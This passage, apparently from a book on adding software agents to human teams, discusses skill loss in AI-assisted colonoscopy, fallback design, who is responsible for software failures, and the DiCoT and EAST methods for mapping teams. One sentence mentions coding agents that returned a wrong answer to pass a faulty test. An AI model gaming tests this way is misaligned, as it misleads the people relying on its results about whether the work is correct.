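The overlapping knowledge that helped the *Palau*'s team came from sailors working their way up from taking bearings to plotting and eventually to quartermaster of the watch, the post with the most responsibility. Beginners can do real work on a moving ship because the first post is simple and others will notice most of their mistakes.

Simple posts are also the easiest to give to software. A camera can take bearings, and a program can log them without ever writing 157 for 175. At first the team loses nothing, because everyone in it learned the old way. Suppose, though, that a quarter of its members leave each year, at random, and that their replacements never take a bearing by hand. The share who have done so after t years is

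0.75ᵗ

which is 42 percent after three years, 24 percent after five and 6 percent after ten. In practice the senior people often stay longest, so the loss stays hidden for a while. The supervisors can still take over from the camera, and a manager who asks them whether the team could manage without it will get an honest yes. When they retire, the people who replace them will have started as plotters, with no experience of what goes wrong at the alidade.

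Teams should protect the jobs that the fallback depends on and those that teach people to check someone else's work. Some other old skills are not worth the effort of preserving. For example, a ship with several independent ways of fixing its position may never again need anyone to take bearings by eye. A team can keep a protected job partly manual as a training post even when software would do it better, provided the software checks the result. This makes the team somewhat less efficient every day, and the post is easy to cut when money is short.

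### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

People can also lose a skill if software does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. AI systems help by drawing a box around suspicious spots on the screen.

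*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

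The paper's results with the AI on make loss of skill less convincing as the only explanation. In the same three months, examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than the 28.4 percent these doctors had managed on their own before. Another trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate from 28.4 percent to 34. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else had changed. Poland had in fact suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, so they did 1,382 examinations in the second period. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried because they had no record of how long each inspection took.

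The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about six per 100 examinations in both periods. The researchers later called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it. Sánchez found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of five millimeters or more, which is slightly different from the Polish study's measure.

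| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterward than before. But for the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, with an average of more than a year between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

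Pedersen and colleagues offer a good explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who expect the AI to draw a box on the screen may search less actively, and that habit could persist on days without AI but fade once the AI is gone for good. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians, whose results hadn't improved with the AI, never relied on it much and so lost little when they stopped using it.

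A third study followed doctors for three years at one Japanese center, where half of the examination rooms had AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room and found no decline in detection without AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), a letter about these results, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. However, invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, and a difference in which patients went to which room seems at least as likely an explanation.

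A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, fairly describes the evidence on lost skill as inconsistent. It would be unwise to tell a hospital that AI ruins its doctors' skills, or to assume that the doctors will perform as well when the AI fails as they did before adopting it, particularly if they have been using it earlier that day.

### Practice without the agent

The usual remedy is to switch the software off from time to time. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose scheduling such periods and tracking performance with and without AI separately. They consider a shift in skills harmless in itself, since a doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths can spend more on inspecting the whole bowel. In their view, it becomes unsafe when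 an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for sessions without AI, particularly for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's boxes instead of polyps.

Supporters of this remedy seem to have missed a reason in the Polish study to doubt that it is enough. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it. If the AI did weaken their detection, that much practice didn't prevent it. They lacked feedback, because a doctor doesn't find out what he or she overlooked in an unaided examination. A better exercise would be for the doctor to examine a recording alone and then replay it with the AI's boxes to learn from any missed growths. A plotter could practice the same way by drawing a fix by hand and comparing it with the program's.

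Keeping separate figures for unaided work is sensible but requires many cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after. A department can collect that many, but one doctor usually can't, so a manager should not read much into an individual's bad month.

Practice also has to resemble the conditions in which people will need the skill. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practiced approaches to a stall in simulators, but at low altitude and in exercises where they expected the stall warning. They had no training in flying by hand at cruising height, where the margin for error is much smaller. Air France has since added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight with reduced computer protection, and on landing without airspeed readings.

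### What to hand over

An agent that can't continue should give people more than an alarm. Suppose the program that replaced the *Palau*'s plotter stops trusting its data. A useful message would fit on a few lines:

- No fix since 10:42, because the gyrocompass and satellite headings differ by six degrees
- Last reliable fix at 10:39, marked on the chart
- Speed 8 knots, shallow water 1,200 yards ahead
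- Navigator has control

The first line gives the cause, which the A330's displays did not show. The second gives people a starting point. The third lets them work out how long they have. At 8 knots the ship covers 800 yards in three minutes, so it will reach the shallows in four and a half, about as long as the crew of Air France 447 had. The last line prevents two people from each assuming the other has taken over.

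Anyone who arrives later also needs to know what has just happened. A strip on the display showing the last five minutes of altitude, speed and control inputs would have shown the captain a steep climb followed by a fall, without his having to ask anyone. A doctor who joins a resuscitation needs a similar record of what the team has given the patient and when. Software is well suited to keeping this record because staff then don't have to interrupt treatment to write things down.

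Where it can, the agent should also keep doing something safe while people work out what is happening. A program steering a ship might hold the last course for 30 seconds if the water ahead is clear. This only helps if the program still has reliable information about the water, which it may not if it has lost track of the ship's position.

A team needs to manage a software agent's return as carefully as its withdrawal. On the A330, a pair of guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared as the speed readings changed. Just before the stall warning, the bars indicated a slight nose-up attitude, and the investigators thought the pilot may have followed them. The investigators recommended a review of whether the crew should have to switch the bars back on. A sound general rule for software agents would be that an agent that has dropped out does not resume giving advice until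 a person has checked its inputs and accepted it again.

### Rehearsing the fallback

A team should rehearse two kinds of agent failure. In the easier one, the agent stops, which an instructor can stage by switching it off halfway through a task. In the other, the agent keeps working but gives a plausible wrong answer, such as a fix 300 yards from the true position, and the team has to notice and decide to stop using it. This second exercise tests very little if the team knows what is coming. It also needs a quiet way to abort, because a false position could endanger a ship in a real channel.

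The rehearsal should use the crew that will actually be aboard. If software lets a ship cut its navigation team from ten people to four, those four have to carry out the fallback. They may need nine minutes for a fix that used to take three. At 10 knots, the ship would then travel 3,000 yards between fixes instead of 1,000. To keep fixes 1,000 yards apart, they would have to slow to a little over 3 knots, and a large ship may not respond to its rudder at that speed. The rehearsal would show that the realistic plan is to anchor or call for a tug, which the captain should know before entering the channel.

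A fallback can provide less than normal service. A hospital that loses its AI can postpone routine screening for a day so that its radiologists can focus on patients who can't wait. But the order of priority has to be set in advance, and the night staff need the authority to use it without first reaching a manager. They also need to know who may declare the agent unfit. On a ship, this could reasonably be anyone who sees that the program's position disagrees with the depth gauge. The navigator would decide afterward whether to switch the program back on.

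## Whether software can be a team member, and who answers for the result

Suppose a navigator switches a plotting program back on, the program plots the ship 300 yards from its true position, and the ship runs aground as a result. The accident raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the bridge, with its crew and equipment, thinks as a single system; whether the program is an agent with purposes of its own; and whether the program can be responsible for the damage.

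Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a guide dog has purposes of its own but wouldn't be prosecuted for leading its owner into traffic, and a company can owe damages even though few people believe it has a mind.

Hutchins's theory also combines several claims, and Blomberg separates four of them: (1) field studies can correct psychologists' ideas of what minds do; (2) a team with its tools computes; (3) thinking can extend beyond the skull; and (4) a team with its tools can have a form of agency, so that the system itself perceives, remembers and reasons. Blomberg finds this last claim contentious. A designer doesn't need it to trace how bearings reach the chart.

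### Does the bridge think?

The sociologist Graham Button admired Hutchins's account of the navigators but thought it would be no less convincing without the cognitive science. Sociologists already had explanations of how people coordinate their work. Talcott Parsons thought people follow shared rules about each other's roles, and Harold Garfinkel studied how they make their actions recognizable to those around them. Button also thought cognitive scientists were wrong to model the mind as a computer, and that applying the model to groups would only extend the mistake.

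One way to answer Button is to find something the theory's vocabulary helps a designer see. Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, follows a call to a company's personnel hotline from someone who wants to confirm that a person works there. The caller gives a social security number. The hotline worker types it into a call record, copies it onto paper, walks about three meters to a shared terminal and looks the person up in another database. The worker is carrying the number from one computer to another on paper, and linking the two systems would remove most of the worker's part in the lookup.

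The terms "representation" and "medium" are useful here because an account of the hotline's shared rules would probably not list every copy of the number. But the example does not support the stronger claim that the hotline thinks.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a tool does not become part of someone's thinking just by affecting it. They joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They are criticizing Andy Clark's theory of the extended mind, but the argument also applies to ships. A nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle, and an alidade can likewise affect a sailor's thinking without being part of it. Anyone who claims that the alidade is part of the thinking needs a "mark of the cognitive," a test that separates thinking from everything else.

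Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of processes involving content whose meaning doesn't come from convention. A sailor's thought about a water tower has this kind of content, while a pencil line on a chart means a bearing only because navigators agree that it does. Adams and Aizawa argue that, on the available evidence, these processes happen only in brains. They also admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

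This test is better at excluding pencils than crews. It rules out any process that has no such content, but the fix cycle has some because its steps include the sailors' thoughts. To exclude the crew, Adams and Aizawa would have to rely on their other argument, that people and tools together process information differently from a brain. Hutchins could accept much of that argument, since he says that groups have different cognitive properties from their members.

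Blomberg also describes a more modest reading by Mark Perry, who treats the theory as a tool for representing a system whose boundaries the analyst chooses. Hutchins rejects this reading, at least for words such as "remembering," which he means literally. For safety work, Perry's reading is enough. A wrong bearing stays in the log whether or not the log is part of a memory, and the same checks will catch it. The vocabulary causes trouble only when someone draws a false conclusion from it, for example that if a crew "knows" about a fault, someone in the crew must know about it.

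### People, things and purposes

Researchers in activity theory, which comes from Russian psychology, start with a person trying to achieve something and study the tools, rules and division of labor that shape the attempt. Bonnie Nardi, who works in this tradition, objected that distributed cognition puts people and things on the same level. Halverson reports that other activity theorists built on this objection. They said distributed cognition ignores people's motives, emotions and consciousness, as well as what is distinctive about computers, which carry out programs precisely and predictably.

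Halverson replies that the shared vocabulary covers only what an observer can follow, such as where a number is and what happens to it next. Using it doesn't imply that a hotline worker is like a telephone. An analyst can include emotion when it visibly affects the work, but may miss feelings that people keep to themselves.

Halverson compares theories to dark glasses, which sharpen some objects and hide others. Activity theorists have good names for the parts of a work setting, which make settings easy to compare but also steer what the theorists notice. Because they put a person at the center, they have trouble with a step that no longer involves anyone, such as a machine answering the hotline. Distributed cognition handles that step easily and gives designers more detail, but it is hard to learn because it has few named concepts and no step-by-step method. Halverson concludes that neither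 theory is enough for people who study computer-supported work.

The reply to Nardi is convincing for telephones and forms, which have no motives for an analyst to overlook. It is weaker for software that chooses its steps by how well they serve a goal. Suppose one ambulance program minimizes the average wait and another minimizes the longest wait. On a quiet night both may send the same ambulances, and an analyst who traced every message would find no difference. On a busy night the first program, unlike the second, might make one remote patient wait 15 minutes longer to save a minute for each of 20 others.

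A designer therefore has to ask of the software, as activity theorists ask of people, what goal it pursues and who chose that goal. The coding agents that returned a wrong answer to pass a faulty test show what can happen when a program's goal differs from the one its users had in mind. Blomberg cites Victor Kaptelinin and Nardi's related point that distributed cognition seems best suited to highly structured systems with one overall goal. Adding an agent can make it less safe to assume that a system has one overall goal. The other half of the activity theorists' charge is weaker now, because nobody can count on a language model to be precise and predictable.

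Software that pursues a goal may still not be an agent in the philosophical sense. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, defines an agent as something that can form intentions and carry them out, and argues that artifacts can't do this, however much they affect their users. Someone might answer that having an intention is just pursuing goals flexibly enough. Engineers don't have to settle this, because the term "software agent" only describes the work a program does.

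Heersmink thinks a person and a tool can form one agent when the tool is so familiar that the person no longer has to think about using it, like a blind man's cane. Clark's conditions for an extended mind include trusting the information more or less automatically. Such trust is a bad target for safety, because a navigator who trusted a plotting program as readily as memory would have a severe case of automation bias. Designers should want the program to be easy to use, but they should also want users to find it easy to doubt what it shows.

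### Where responsibility stops

In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the philosopher of science Giere accepts that people and instruments can form large cognitive systems but would restrict agency to the people. He regards such systems more as hybrids of humans and artifacts than as unified wholes. On this view, a computation can be spread across the people and instruments on a ship, but only the people have intentions.

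The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson disagrees. According to Heersmink, Hanson holds that if a person and a machine act together, the combination is responsible. His example is a court suspending a reckless driver's license, which breaks up the offending combination of driver and car. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, answers that an object isn't responsible for an outcome merely because the outcome couldn't have happened without it. Heersmink adds that only the driver suffers from the suspension, since it makes no difference to the car whether anyone drives it. Hanson's example is still a good model for dealing with faulty software, because taking an agent out of service protects people even though it punishes nobody.

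Heersmink applies the argument to a navigation team like the one on the *Palau*. If a sailor fails to calibrate an alidade and the ship hits a rock, the sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility under navy policy. If the alidade malfunctions, Heersmink would hold none of them responsible, because the accident was beyond human control. This seems to overlook the people who bought the instrument and decided how often to inspect it.

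Heersmink's other example involves something closer to a software agent. In 2012 Apple's new map program directed drivers onto an airport taxiway in Alaska and into a national park in Australia. Apple removed the executive in charge of the software, and Heersmink thinks drivers who follow such directions are partly responsible too. A company also decides how a software agent behaves and can change it after the sale, so many of the people responsible are not on the bridge.

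Institutions can also be responsible. *Socializing Responsibility* argues that an institution may be to blame when individuals reasonably believe something false, because people depend on others to show them which sources are reliable. If a hospital tells its nurses that it has tested a program thoroughly when it has not, a nurse who trusts the program acts reasonably. The hospital can answer for the false assurance, since it can pay compensation and change its procedures. So Giere's view that responsibility stays with people needs only a small extension to include the organizations they run.

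### Teammate, tool or surroundings

Researchers who call software a teammate often mean quite different things. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote a recent definition in which people and at least partly autonomous AI systems act as team members with unique and complementary abilities. Under this definition, the members depend on each other, pursue a common goal and adapt their roles as they work. Hughes and Habli compared the definition with what researchers had studied in 54 experiments from 53 papers. Most of the experiments fell into five types.

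| Type of team | Members | How they work | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person and one AI | The AI usually recommends and the person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Everyone has a different job and all work closely together | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI | They have different jobs and go back and forth, with one in charge | 6 |
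| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI | They do the same job and share the lead | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | They do the same job and share the lead | 3 |

A finding about one type may not apply to another. For example, an experiment on sharing the lead in a video game is weak evidence about how a radiologist accepts or rejects a program's suggestions. Most of the experiments had only one person and one AI, and the most common task was a game, so "human-AI teaming" research offers less evidence than it seems to for anyone who runs a crew of ten.

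Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading of the definition would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46 percent. It would exclude those with AI assistants, which are hard to distinguish from tools, and those with teams whose members do the same job, because no member has a unique ability. But the definition is wrong to require a unique ability, since two airline pilots who can each fly the airplane would not be a team by that standard either.

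Other researchers use "teammate" more broadly. Fiore and Wiltshire (2016), in *Technology as Teammate*, want studies of teams to include the artifacts that hold and develop a team's knowledge. They cite anesthesia teams that relied on monitors and whiteboards as well as on each other to stay aware of the situation. This is close to Hutchins's approach and good advice for researchers. However, if a whiteboard counts as a teammate, calling a new program one doesn't help a manager decide whether it needs duties, supervision or a way to report problems.

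The choice of word may also affect how people behave. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that how people respond to a disagreement with AI depends on how they picture the AI. Someone who sees it as an advanced tool will treat the disagreement as a technical matter and look at the data and the method, while someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate may take the disagreement personally and feel that the AI is unsupportive or has overstepped its role. The researchers call their theory preliminary because there is little evidence yet about such conflicts.

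If a program reports that the last fix is wrong, a navigator who thinks of it as a tool will probably check the bearings. One who thinks of it as a colleague may take the report as criticism, but may also be more willing to explain why one landmark was hard to see. That explanation could be valuable, since people in the drone experiments tended to ignore a pilot they believed was a program. Matthews and colleagues also warn that operators often ignore the machine when they disagree with it, and so miss its advice when it is right.

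The case for calling software a "tool" is partly moral, because the word makes clear that someone is using it. The word also encourages a style of design in which objects stay visible and people can act on them quickly and undo what they have done. Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Channels and Substrates*, trace this style to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Hughes and Habli ask whether it helps to describe AI in terms made for human teams, since with some generosity one could describe a calculator that way. But a program can act while nobody is watching, even if people call it a tool. A ship's crew that relies on a program to warn of shallow water has given it a lookout's job.

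A designer can also build the intelligence into the team's surroundings instead of adding a member. The green arc on Boeing's map display is a simple example, and it leaves the decision to the pilot. A chart table could shade water that is too shallow for the ship, or mark a bearing that doesn't fit the others. Everyone at the table would see the same thing, and nobody would have to stop and answer a message.

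Elmqvist and colleagues treat people, devices and physical surroundings equally as media and ask which ones work in a given place, which is useful for planning such a design. For example, voice commands suffer from noise on a factory floor and disturb other people in a shared control room. In intelligent surroundings, people may not notice when the software has made a choice, such as dropping an odd bearing. The software should therefore add information to what people see and leave the original in place.

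The software on a ship's bridge doesn't all need the same label, since even one program might shade the chart, answer the navigator's questions and call out a warning. A sensible compromise is to treat software as a team member when planning the work, listing its duties and the people who depend on them, but not to hold it accountable for the result.

### Blame and the duty to oversee

Keeping responsibility with people doesn't ensure that the right people bear it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the companies behind it. The crash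 of Air France 447 is one of her cases, though a Paris court has since convicted the airline and the manufacturer.

Splitting work among many people and programs makes it more likely that the last person to touch the controls will be blamed for an accident. When everyone contributed a little, investigators may find no one who clearly caused it, and that person is easy to identify. Hughes and Habli warn of a related "responsibility gap," in which nobody had enough control over the software to deserve the blame, and think clearer definitions of human-AI teams would help prevent it. A definition can establish who was in the team, but not whether the person at the screen had a fair chance to stop the mistake.

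The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

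An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to listed sensitive uses such as dispatching ambulances, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. The Act leaves most equipment for ships and aircraft to those industries' own rules.

An oversight duty can reduce the problem Elish describes if it forces a hospital to give staff the time and information to catch mistakes. But if the hospital merely names an overseer, the duty can make the problem worse, because the overseer becomes the obvious person to blame. Suppose a program assigns 120 ambulances an hour and a proper check of one assignment takes two minutes. A dispatcher who does nothing else can check only 30 of them. It would be unfair to blame that dispatcher for missing a mistake among the other 90, and responsibility for those should lie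 with whoever decided that one dispatcher was enough.

An organization can do this calculation before it installs the program and record who is responsible for the assignments that nobody checks. The contract should state the supplier's share of the responsibility, as Utah's agreement with the company behind the acne app does.

The program should also record what it displayed to the dispatcher and when. After an accident, investigators can usually recover the data the program received. If they have no record of the screen, they may judge the dispatcher as if all that data had been on it.

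## How to map a team before adding a software agent

A hospital needs to know how its staff work now before it can judge what a new program will change. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects on the safety of AI and autonomous machines, in settings from hospitals to quarries. Only one project used a method for understanding the wider system of work. Researchers on that project observed and interviewed staff at the Welsh ambulance service before recommending how to use an AI tool that had already been tried in Copenhagen.

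Distributed cognition is suited to mapping a team, but Halverson complained that it had no step-by-step method. Researchers have since developed several. DiCoT helps an observer describe how a small team handles information, and EAST turns a description into networks that an analyst can examine one link at a time.

### DiCoT

Ann Blandford and Dominic Furniss of University College London developed DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork) in a large ambulance control room. An analyst using it describes the team under five themes.

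| Theme | What the analyst describes | A question to ask before adding an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How information moves through the team and changes form | Who brings information together from several sources? |
| Physical layout | Where people and equipment are, and what each person can see and hear | What do people overhear now that an agent would send silently? |
| Artifacts | How tools and displays change the thinking people have to do | Which comparisons do people make by eye? |
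| Social structure | Who is responsible for what, and who knows what | Who knows enough about a colleague's job to catch a mistake? |
| Change over time | How the tools and skills came to be as they are | Why did staff stop using the last new feature? |

The analyst first chooses an activity, such as giving drugs by infusion, and lists the neighboring activities to leave out. Rajkomar and Blandford added this list in their study of infusion pumps because nobody can watch everything that happens in an intensive care unit. The analyst then observes and interviews people at work, and draws the information flow, the layout and the artifacts, in that order. Gaps in the drawings become questions for the next visit. The other two themes are optional, but skipping them would be unwise when the plan is to replace part of someone's job.

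Each theme has a set of principles that the analyst uses as a checklist. *Using the DiCoT framework for integrated multimodal analysis in mixed-reality training environments* (Vatral, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) lists 18. *Learning Contextual Inquiry and Distributed Cognition* (Berndt, Furniss and Blandford, 2014) adds four more, for social structure and change over time.

Some principles describe parts of the team. An information hub is a person or device where several channels meet and someone makes decisions. A buffer holds new information until the hub can deal with it, as when a colleague answers a doctor's phone during a difficult procedure. Other principles describe why some arrangements work better. A face-to-face conversation usually conveys more than a phone call. People can coordinate without an overall plan if local events trigger the right actions, as when the 727's first officer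 set the flaps and the captain began a set of checks. A display is more helpful the more directly it shows the gap between the current state and the goal, as a speed bug does.

Erik Berndt, who was new to both DiCoT and anesthesia, watched anesthetists at a London hospital for 40 hours, during ten liver operations and one eye operation. A barrier separated them from the surgeons, whose masks hid most of their expressions. The patient's face was covered too, so the anesthetists learned about the patient almost entirely from a monitor. The pumps hung one above another on a single stand, so the upper ones could hide the lower ones.

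Often only one anesthetist was in the room and had to phone a colleague. By the DiCoT principles, the team had then lost a hub, because each anesthetist combines information from the surgeons, the monitors and the other anesthetist. It had also lost a buffer and a second person to check important actions. A hospital that wants software to let one anesthetist do the work of two should ask what will replace each of these.

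The most practical finding came from the theme of change over time. One syringe pump had an advanced mode that could help both patient and anesthetist, but staff rarely used it. Berndt and colleagues first thought the instructions needed improving. When Berndt traced how different technologies had come into use, he saw that the mode depended on monitoring equipment the hospital did not have, so better instructions would have made no difference.

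Berndt had spent the previous five weeks using a simpler method, contextual inquiry, and thought the work was already highly efficient. Using DiCoT changed his mind, though knowing the operating rooms much better by then also helped. He found DiCoT hard to learn, partly because he had to piece it together from papers that applied it in different ways. While collecting data, he was still asking in his diary what counted as a transformation of information and who counted as a buffer.

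The cause of a problem may lie outside the room where it appears. *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics* describes an extended version of DiCoT that applies the five themes in three layers, from a device's immediate surroundings to the ward and then the hospital or beyond. In one case, the way a hospital had set up its pump alarms affected staff and patients at the bedside. An analyst who watched only the nurse and the pump would have seen the problem but missed the hospital's decision that led to it.

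### EAST and broken links

Neville Stanton and his colleagues introduced EAST, or Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, in 2005. It represents a team as three networks. The task network has an arrow from each activity to the ones it affects. The social network shows which people, machines and organizations pass information to each other. The information network connects related pieces of information. The analyst then combines the three by labeling each piece of information with who or what holds it and which task uses it.

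Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, add a stage called broken links. They think most accidents in these systems happen at least partly because information fails to get from one person, machine or task to another. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after it left harbor with its bow doors open, because the information that they were open never reached the bridge.

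To break a link, the analyst picks an arrow in the social or task network and uses the combined network to look up what information should pass along it. For each item, the analyst assumes it doesn't arrive, writes down what could go wrong, and proposes a way to prevent it. The analyst doesn't break links in the information network, because information goes missing only when someone or something fails to pass it on or use it.

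Stanton and Harvey tried this on a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet flies low toward a frigate to imitate a missile, so the crew can practice detecting one. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, which would measure its height above the water precisely, and in 2000 one of the jets struck the sea, though nobody died. The navy raised the minimum height, and raised it again after less experienced pilots joined the program.

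The social network had seven members, including the pilot, the regulator and the sea, which gives the others information but receives none. It had 19 links, and the task network had 12. Breaking these links one at a time revealed 137 risks. One was that the officer responsible for flight safety might not hear about near misses, and the expert Stanton and Harvey interviewed said that pilots differed in what they chose to report.

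Another risk came from the link between flying the jet and training the crew. At the new height the Hawk no longer behaves like a missile that skims the waves, so the crew gets less realistic practice. A rule that protected the pilots had moved some of the risk to the frigate, which illustrates why it is useful to map the whole system. However, Stanton and Harvey already mention this side effect in their history of the exercise, so the method may only have organized a point that the expert had made.

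The figure of 137 also overstates the number of separate problems. Sixteen of the risks concern only the pilot and the responsible officer, and some are nearly the same. For instance, one is that pilots don't hear how likely a risk is, and another that they don't hear how severe it is. Many of the proposed remedies only require someone to pass on the missing information, leaving the designer to work out how.

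Analysts also calculate numbers from the networks. The simplest is density, the share of possible links that actually exist. In a network with n members, each one can send information to n − 1 others, so

density = links ÷ n(n − 1)

The Hawk's social network has a density of 19 ÷ 42, or 0.45. Analysts find the most connected member by calculating sociometric status, the sum of a member's incoming and outgoing links divided by n − 1. The Hawk's pilot scored highest, at 1.33.

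### An invented hospital example

In this invented example, a patient in a hospital's intensive care unit receives heparin from a pump. Too much heparin can cause bleeding and too little can let a clot form, so staff test the patient's blood every six hours and adjust the rate. The team consists of a physician, a pharmacist, a nurse, the record system, the pump, and a monitor that shows heart rate and blood pressure. The laboratory is outside the team's boundary, but its results appear in the record.

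| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Record system | Orders |
| Physician | Nurse | The plan and the reasons for it, aloud |
| Physician | Pharmacist | Answers about orders |
| Pharmacist | Record system | Approval or correction of orders |
| Pharmacist | Physician | Questions about orders |
| Nurse | Record system | Drugs given, and observations |
| Nurse | Physician | Concerns about the patient, aloud |
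| Nurse | Pump | The rate |
| Record system | Physician | Test results and history |
| Record system | Pharmacist | New orders |
| Record system | Nurse | Approved orders |
| Pump | Nurse | Current rate and alarms |
| Monitor | Nurse | Heart rate, blood pressure and alarms |
| Monitor | Record system | Readings to store |

Six members could have 30 links and these have 14, so the density is 14 ÷ 30, or 0.47.

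The hospital now adds a software agent to adjust the heparin. The agent reads test results from the record, writes new orders there, and sends the nurse's phone a message with the new rate, the reason for it and the time of the next test. These three links bring the total to 17. Seven members could have 42 links, so the density falls to 17 ÷ 42, or 0.40.

All 14 old links are still there, so the lower density doesn't mean communication has become worse. A seventh member adds 12 possible links, and the agent would have to use six of them to keep the density from falling. Giving the agent more links just to raise the density would be a mistake, since every message takes someone's attention.

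The numbers also don't reflect a more important change, which is that the physician no longer decides the heparin rate and therefore no longer explains it. The physician and nurse still talk, so the link between them remains on the map.

| What the nurse needs to know | Source before | Source with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The new rate | Physician and record | Agent's message, and the agent's order in the record |
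| The reason for the change | Physician | Agent's message only |
| When the next test is due | Physician | Agent's message only |
| That heparin must stop before a procedure | Physician | Physician, but the agent doesn't hear it |
| Blood pressure | Monitor | Monitor |

The new rate still reaches the nurse by two routes, the phone and the record, but the agent now writes both. If it calculates the wrong dose, both will show the same error. The phone message may also arrive before the pharmacist has checked the order. The agent now chooses the dose of a dangerous drug, yet its sociometric status is only 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, lower than that of any of the three people.

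Suppose the link from the agent to the nurse breaks because the phone's battery is flat. A test shows that the patient's blood is clotting too slowly, so the agent orders a lower rate and the pharmacist approves it. The nurse is busy with another patient and doesn't open the record for 40 minutes, so the pump keeps running at the old rate. Before the hospital had the agent, the physician might have told the nurse in person. The order contains no reason for the change, so when the nurse sees it, they may not think to check for bleeding.

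Suppose that new test results stop reaching the agent, although staff can still see them. If the agent keeps using the morning's result, which called for more heparin, it may raise the rate every six hours while the patient's blood is already clotting too slowly. The other links still work normally, so the pharmacist receives a series of orders that are each within the usual range, and the nurse gets a plausible reason with every one.

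The hospital can reduce both hazards by changing what the existing links carry. Each order in the record should include the reason, the test result behind it and the time of that test. The pharmacist can then notice that an evening order depends on a morning result, and the nurse can find the reason without the phone. The agent should also wait for the pharmacist's approval before it sends the message. These changes don't affect the density.

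Two new links would also help. The agent should alert the physician if the nurse doesn't acknowledge a message within five minutes or if a test result is overdue. If a result is overdue, the agent should also stop changing the rate. The physician needs a way to put the agent on hold before a procedure. The team would then have 19 links and a density of 0.45.

The analyst then has to break the new links too. If the physician forgets to lift the hold after the procedure, the patient goes without heparin and may develop a clot. As with the Hawk and the frigate, a measure against one risk has created another risk. Each hold should therefore have an end time, when the agent asks the physician whether to resume.

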